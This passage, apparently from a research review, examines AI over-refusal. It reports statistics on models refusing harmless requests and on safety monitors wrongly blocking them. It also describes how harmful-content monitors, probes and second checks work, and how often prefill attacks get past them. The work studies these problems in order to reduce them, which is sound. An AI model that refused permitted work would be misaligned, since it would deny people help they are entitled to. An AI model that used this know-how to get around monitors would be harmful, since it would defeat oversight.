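| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 0.050% |

More than nine-tenths of the fall in the rate had happened by the second row, which still used the old design. The rate then halved when Anthropic replaced the separate prompt and response classifiers with one that reads the response in the context of the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues used their ordinary prompt classifier for this, with no special training for unfinished responses. The rate rose from 0.036% to 0.050% after they added the probe. The probe's clearest benefit was to reduce computation to about an eighth of what the previous system needed.

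These figures don't show that the probe caused the rise either. The systems guarded different versions of Claude at different times. The 0.38% was an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and that system looked only for chemical weapons, while the later systems also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic tuned the thresholds of the intermediate systems to refuse about 0.1% of WildChat, so their low refusal rates partly result from that choice. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so each rate is an upper limit on overblocking.

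An earlier and much larger fall in refusals came without localization. Sharma and colleagues gave outside attackers a prototype that refused about 44% of traffic, while an improved version for the same kinds of weapons refused 1.74%. To improve it, they greatly expanded their written list of harmless topics, adjusted the thresholds and added more varied training examples. Throughout, they trained the response classifier to predict the complete response's label at every token, which is close to copying that label onto each token.

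Cunningham and colleagues provide better evidence for localization. They compared probes at a fixed refusal rate, and fewer attacks got through with averaging and the weighted loss. A developer could instead raise the threshold until as many attacks succeeded as before, which would reduce refusals, but the paper doesn't report by how much.

The weighted loss also doesn't stop the probe from reacting to topics. Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did, though they give no figures. All the monitors in this comparison refused the same share of WildChat, so the overall rate didn't show this difference. Sharma and colleagues had also found that refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. A monitor that blocks only one response in 2,000 may still be a nuisance to chemists if most of its mistakes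 are about chemistry.

### What happens after a flag

A false alarm blocks a harmless response only if the service refuses everything the monitor flags. In Anthropic's latest system, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, and the final decision depends on a weighted sum of their scores. In a shadow deployment, where the system classified real traffic without acting on it, the probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic, but the complete system would have refused only 0.05%. So about 99% of the flagged exchanges passed the second check.

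The savings can be large even if the second check is expensive. Suppose refusing a harmless response costs 100 units and a second check costs 1. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses and refuses them all costs 5 units per harmless response. If the second check clears 98% of those flags, the cost falls to

0.05 × (1 + 0.02 × 100) = 0.15 units.

In such a system, making the first monitor more precise helps much less. It mainly has to avoid missing harm, because the second check runs only on the responses it flags. The second check can also wrongly clear a harmful response. If the first monitor catches 95% of harm and the second confirms 95% of that, the system catches only about 90%. The developer can compensate by lowering the first threshold, since the extra false alarms cause few problems.

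Wang and colleagues tested a second check on its own. A streaming monitor may falsely block a response at the last word of "how to overdose", for example, even when the text is about preventing overdoses. In FreoStream, when the monitor flags a response, a second model predicts how it will continue, reasons about the whole and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe". With GPT-4o writing the responses, the second check reduced over-refusal from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the share of successful attacks rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. With DeepSeek-R1, over-refusal fell from 20.9% to 9.4%.

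This reduction is much larger than any produced by changing the training labels, except in the comparison with a classifier that had never seen unfinished text. The second model had more time to reason and a guess at how the response would continue, but no labels for where the harm was. GPT-5 classified responses as over-refusals, so some of these may have been refusals by the chatbot itself, but that would affect the system equally with and without the second check.

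*PGuard* reports a similar benefit on easier material. Its probe flagged 0.215% of Alpaca's responses, and a second model that reasons before giving a verdict reduced this to 0.056%, or 16 responses. In a separate test on attacks, the second check improved precision but could not recover anything the probe had missed.

A second check works best when the two monitors make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and their larger classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, but they measured this on attempted attacks. Two monitors can score attacks differently and still flag the same harmless chemistry, in which case the second check would not correct the first monitor's false alarms.

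The second check takes time, which is a problem when responses are streamed. FreoStream runs this check while the chatbot keeps writing, and the second model can produce up to 1,024 tokens before giving a verdict. If the text is held back until then, every false alarm causes a pause, which is still better than a refusal.

Generating a new response or switching to another model works well when the monitor flagged a harmless response by chance. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses at random, it will flag two in a row only 0.25% of the time. But if it flagged an answer for being about paracetamol, it will probably flag the next one too, whichever model writes it. A monitor that reacts only to the dose would let the new answer through, so localization could still reduce wrongful blocking even if the service never refuses at the first flag.

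## Whether localized training makes models refuse fewer harmless requests

Over-refusal comes mostly from the chatbot's own training, and the argument that localized training would reduce it has four steps:

1. Training on whole responses penalizes harmless sentences along with harmful ones.
2. The model learns to treat harmless wording as a reason to refuse.
3. Penalizing only the harmful part would prevent this.
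4. The model would then refuse fewer harmless requests.

The first step is true of ordinary reinforcement learning and of most preference pairs, which apply one judgment to every token. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) also argues that equal updates on the harmful and harmless parts of a response are suboptimal. But a penalty on "See a doctor if the pain lasts longer than three days" makes the model less likely to write that sentence without necessarily making it more likely to write "I can't help with that".

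### Where refusals come from

What a penalized model does instead depends on what the training rewards. Developers often pair a harmful response with a refusal of the same request and train the model with DPO. Suppose the refusal begins with "I", the harmful response begins with "Sure", and the model gives each word a probability of 0.5. Leaving out a common factor, raising the log-probability of "I" lowers the logit of "Sure" by 0.5, and lowering the log-probability of "Sure" lowers that logit by another 0.5.

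A perfect localization method would find the harm later in the response and give "Sure" a weight of zero. Training would then no longer make "Sure" less likely, but it would still make the preferred refusal more likely, so the model would still learn to refuse this request and perhaps others like it. If the preferred response were a corrected answer, there would be no refusal to learn. The choice of preferred response could therefore matter more than which tokens are penalized.

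### Counting refusals

XSTest has 250 handwritten harmless prompts that sound risky. OR-Bench has about 80,000 such prompts written by a language model, including a hard subset of 1,319. Researchers also use the risky-sounding harmless prompts in OKTest (300), PHTest (3,269) and CoCoNot (379).

Many studies count refusals by searching responses for typical phrases. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a list that includes "illegal" and "not recommended". This method would count "More than eight tablets a day is not recommended" as a refusal and miss an evasive answer that contains no listed phrase. Using a language model as the judge avoids some of these errors, but the results then depend on that model's standard for what counts as an answer.

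### Harmless wording in harmful requests

Xue and colleagues tested whether models learn to treat harmless wording as a reason to refuse. They gave GPT-4o harmful requests and asked it to list the harmless events in each, then write a version that kept those events but removed the harm. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one for help opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. If GPT-4o wouldn't answer the new version, the researchers repeated the extraction. They then had GPT-4o rephrase each harmless version at three levels of decreasing similarity to the original.

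The table shows how often an uncensored Llama 3 model refused these requests before and after training. Training used a weight of 0.2 for refusals of harmful requests and 0.8 for helpful answers to harmless ones.

| Harmless request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the harmful original | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
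| Several elements dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% |

The decline from 71.4% to 45.4% is good evidence that the model had learned to refuse harmless content that appeared in the harmful requests. The test can't measure what share of a model's learned cues are harmless, because GPT-4o had removed the harmful ones. Similarity to harmful requests also can't explain all refusals of harmless ones. After supervised training with Alpaca's ordinary instructions as the harmless data, the same Llama model refused 96% of grade-school math problems, which have little in common with requests for help with crimes.

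As a remedy, Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 examples that pair requests based on the harmless versions with helpful answers. Similarly, the remedy for the greeting that appeared only in harmful responses was to add harmless responses containing it. The table compares the two sets of harmless examples. Its last two columns show how often the models failed to refuse harmful requests from another test, SORRY-Bench.

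| Training and model | Hard OR-Bench refused, Alpaca | Hard OR-Bench refused, matched | Harmful not refused, Alpaca | Harmful not refused, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Llama 3 | 99.9% | 59.2% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Supervised, Qwen2.5 | 99.6% | 51.6% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Supervised with prefilled openings, Llama 2 | 99.9% | 55.3% | 18.2% | 25.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, Llama 3 | 98.5% | 57.1% | 8.2% | 25.3% |

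Over-refusal fell by more than 40 points in every row, but the models also answered more harmful requests, so part of the fall may come from refusing fewer requests of every kind. The models they were compared with also refused nearly every OR-Bench prompt, whereas the Llama 3 model had refused only 16.8% of those prompts before safety training.

The closeness of the match did matter. Building the harmless examples from versions with one element dropped raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests in the Koala set from 21.1% to 54.6%, while lowering the rate of failures to refuse harmful requests from 8.0% to 3.5%.

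These results support the idea that models learn harmless cues. But those cues are in the requests, so marking harmful sentences in the responses would not change this training.

### Refusals learned from correct labels

Over-refusal can persist even when the training data includes risky-sounding harmless requests with helpful answers. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* explains this through gradients, the directions in which each example moves the model's internal numbers. For a harmless request that sounds risky, let

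m = log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer).

One small training step on harmful requests changes m by about

η (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harmful,

where η is the learning rate and g_harmful is the gradient of the loss for refusing the harmful requests. The other two are the gradients for refusing and for answering the harmless request. If g_harmful has an inner product of 0.6 with g_refuse and 0.2 with g_help, the step raises m by 0.4η. The researchers found this kind of imbalance in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Refusals of different requests use much the same words, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up.

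The GOAL method removes from g_help the part that lies along the main refusal directions. This projection changes only the updates from the risky-sounding harmless examples. It leaves g_harmful unchanged, so refusal training still affects harmless requests as the formula describes. GOAL also trains the model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless requests apart.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* also attributes these refusals to the similarity between harmful and harmless requests, and proposes a remedy without localization, called contrastive refinement. It adds a stage before safety training that pushes apart the representations of the two kinds of request in a middle layer. This stage raised the share of OR-Bench prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 34% to 71%, while its share of safe responses to harmful requests fell only from 95% to 94%. Adding the same harmless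 prompts to ordinary safety training raised the share of OR-Bench prompts answered only to 53%. The refined model's answers were slightly worse, winning 45.8% of comparisons with those of the ordinary model.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* compared both methods with ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows the share of hard OR-Bench prompts that each model answered.

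| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Contrastive refinement | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 62.3% | 58.1% | 63.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.5% | 66.0% | 73.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20.0% | 59.0% | 61.9% | 73.0% |

On the two Llama models, ordinary fine-tuning produced about three-quarters of GOAL's improvement. The 500 training examples included 100 risky-sounding harmless requests with helpful answers, some of them from OR-Bench itself. The gain extended to OKTest, which supplied no training examples, where the smaller Llama went from answering 76.0% of requests to 92.3%. Its safety score on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, stayed at 96%. Contrastive refinement was less reliable in this comparison than in its developers' tests, and on XSTest it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for Gemma and the larger Llama.

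These gains required no harmful responses in the training data. Training on a small number of well-chosen harmless requests can substantially reduce over-refusal without any localization.

### W-DOOR: giving some words of a refusal more weight

Token weights can also apply to the safe response. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, first built a method called DOOR. It makes harmful responses less likely, and it trains the model to refuse even after the opening words of a harmful response. A weighted version, W-DOOR, multiplies the loss on each token of the refusal by

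βₜ = [π*(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ)]^(1/τ),

where π* is a model already trained with DPO, π_ref is the model from before safety training, and both probabilities depend on the preceding text. Zhao and colleagues set τ to 5. If "cannot" has a probability of 0.32 under the first model and 0.01 under the second, the ratio is 32 and the weight is 2.

W-DOOR's token weights emphasize the words that turn a response into a refusal. They don't identify the harmful words, and the penalty still covers the whole harmful response. W-DOOR therefore tests whether token weights help with safety, but not whether penalizing only the harmful part makes models refuse fewer harmless requests.

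Zhao and colleagues trained each model for ten passes through the data. On Gemma-2-2B, both the refusal rate on XSTest and the success rate of attacks fell as W-DOOR training continued. They conclude that there is no clear trade-off between the two. But W-DOOR's token weights don't explain the joint fall, because both rates often fell with continued training under other methods too. Every method also included training on ordinary requests with helpful answers, which made up 80% of the weight in the loss.

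Comparing DOOR with W-DOOR isolates the effect of the weights. In the attacks, an adversary writes the first words of a harmful response and the model has to continue it.

| | Llama-3-8B, attacks that succeeded | Llama-3-8B, XSTest refused | Gemma-2-2B, attacks that succeeded | Gemma-2-2B, XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 40.9% | 34.6% | 42.2% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 40.7% | 0.9% | 40.7% |
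| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 44.0% | 0.5% | 44.0% |

The weights made both models safer and raised the refusal rate by 3.3 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise to too much emphasis on turning to a refusal.

However, the refusal rates may not measure over-refusal. The paper describes the test as 350 harmless XSTest prompts, but XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts. A single run on 350 prompts also couldn't produce the reported 42.2%, since 147 refusals would give 42.0% and 148 would give 42.3%. All the reported rates fit 450 prompts, the size of the full XSTest set, which includes 200 harmful prompts. If the test used the full set, a model that refused every harmful prompt and no harmless ones would have a refusal rate of 44.4%, so the extra refusals under W-DOOR could be correct.

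Zhao and colleagues offer a second explanation that does involve localization. They cut the harmful response at a random point and train the model to refuse from there, so some cuts come before any harm. In the paracetamol answer, a cut after the second sentence would teach the model to refuse after two sound statements about the drug. A developer who knew where the harm began could make every cut after that point. This might reduce over-refusal, but the experiments don't test it.

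### Smaller penalties in other places

*SafeSteer* comes closer to comparing a localized penalty with a general one. Li, An and colleagues add a "refusal direction" to a model's activations, which makes it refuse almost everything, even "Who is Larry Page?" They then train a normal copy of the model to imitate this teacher on 100 harmful requests. SafeSteer adjusts the probabilities of only the 50 tokens most typical of the teacher's refusals, such as "Sorry" and "illegal", whereas ordinary imitation would adjust the probabilities of all the tokens the model can write.

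Restricting the training this way preserved other abilities better. The smallest Llama model averaged 44.9% on mathematics and code with the restriction and 41.1% without it. The differences for the other three models ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 points.

Li, An and colleagues also measured refusals on 805 ordinary, harmless requests. The rate rose from 2.2% to 4.0% for one Qwen model and from 1.4% to 2.7% for another, and changed by less than half a percentage point for the two Llama models. The teacher refused at least 95% of the same requests, so the models picked up little of its over-refusal. But the test covered only the restricted version, so it's unclear whether the restriction was responsible. And because the restriction selects the same 50 vocabulary tokens at every point in a response, it doesn't locate any harm.

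*A2D* (2025) applies token-level training to diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. It trains the model to produce a stop marker wherever it would otherwise fill in part of a harmful response. The stated aim is to stop at harmful spans, but the training seems to give every masked token in a harmful response the same target. If so, the method copies the whole response's label to each masked token, although the result looks like localized control.

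*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* uses a safety classifier to score a response segment by segment as it grows, and training reinforces the safe segments and suppresses the unsafe ones. The method aims to keep a model safe when customers train it on their own data, and its main reported benefit is greater safety. A safer model could refuse more harmless requests, fewer, or the same number.

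### Rewarding safe partial answers

Training can discourage unnecessary refusals without locating harm if it gives them a low reward. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Earlier OpenAI models learned to decide from a request whether to comply or refuse. The new method judges the response and allows a partial answer, such as general information without instructions that someone could act on. Its reward is

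r = h · s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A refusal can earn some reward for helpfulness if it explains itself or offers a useful alternative.

Suppose a model writes three answers to the question about paracetamol, and the safety policy covers medical errors. The correct answer scores 1 for both safety and helpfulness and gets a reward of 1. The dangerous answer scores 0 for safety and gets a reward of 0. The third answer, a refusal, is safe but scores only 0.2 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.2. If the algorithm subtracts the average reward of 0.4, the advantages are +0.6, −0.4 and −0.2. Training therefore makes the refusal less likely, even though it also penalizes the harmless sentences in the dangerous answer.

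This works because one of the answers was correct. If the model had written only the dangerous answer and the refusal, the average would be 0.1 and the refusal would receive +0.1. A model that rarely writes a safe and useful answer can therefore still learn to refuse.

OpenAI's researchers compared this method with refusal training, using two otherwise similar models. Human reviewers judged the models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal behavior, including harmless and ambiguous ones. They rated 90% of responses safe for the model trained with this method and 87% for the refusal-trained model. They preferred the first model's response for helpfulness in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

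The result is good evidence that one judgment per response can improve helpfulness without making a model less safe, but weaker evidence that it reduces over-refusal. In a separate automated evaluation, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests, but only slightly for harmless ones. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a response with only safety advice 2, so better refusals could account for much of the gain on malicious requests. The researchers changed both the example answers and the reward, and either change could have helped.

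*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift from bare refusals toward safe, informative responses. Its own method makes refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. This could help people whose harmless requests are refused, but it would not reduce the number of such refusals.

### The missing experiment

None of these results shows how often a model refuses harmless requests when the only change is which parts of a harmful response are penalized. The FineHarm paper's test of token-weighted DPO is the closest in design, but it measured harm and general helpfulness instead of refusals. Perhaps nobody has published a direct test on XSTest or OR-Bench.

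A direct test would train copies of one model on the same requests and responses, with people marking the harmful parts. The total weight of the penalty should also be the same. For the paracetamol answer, counting each of its 65 words as one token, the three versions could be:

| Version | Tokens penalized | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Response-level | all 65 | 12/65, or about 0.18 |
| Localized | the 12 in the fourth sentence | 1 |
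| Random | 12 consecutive tokens at a random position | 1 |

Like shuffling the harm scores in the FineHarm experiment, the random version would check whether any benefit really comes from finding the harm.

The experimenter should run all three versions twice, once with refusals as the preferred responses and once with safe, useful answers. The useful answers should not be edited copies of the harmful ones, because ordinary DPO cancels out everything before the first difference between two responses. Edited copies would therefore already localize much of the penalty in the response-level version. The token-weighted versions would also need the same weights on any opening that the two responses share, or they would accidentally reward its words.

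The experimenter also has to compare refusals when the three versions are equally harmless. Stronger training usually makes a model refuse more of everything, so a single comparison could favor whichever version learned least. The experimenter could train each version at several strengths, measure how often it responds harmfully to a separate set of requests, and compare refusals at the strength where each version's responses are harmful, say, 5% of the time. The separate set should include ordinary questions like the one about paracetamol, since a model can give a harmful answer to a harmless request.

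XSTest alone would be too small to detect a modest effect. If two models each refuse about 20% of its 250 harmless prompts, chance can produce a difference of about 7 percentage points. With the 1,319 hard prompts in OR-Bench, that difference shrinks to about 3 points. Results also vary between training runs, so each version of the model would need to be trained several times.

If localization reduces over-refusal only when the preferred responses are useful answers, developers who pair harmful responses with refusals would have to change their training pairs before better labels could help. If it also works when the preferred responses are refusals, the next step would be to replace the human marks with a monitor's scores and measure how much of the benefit remains.
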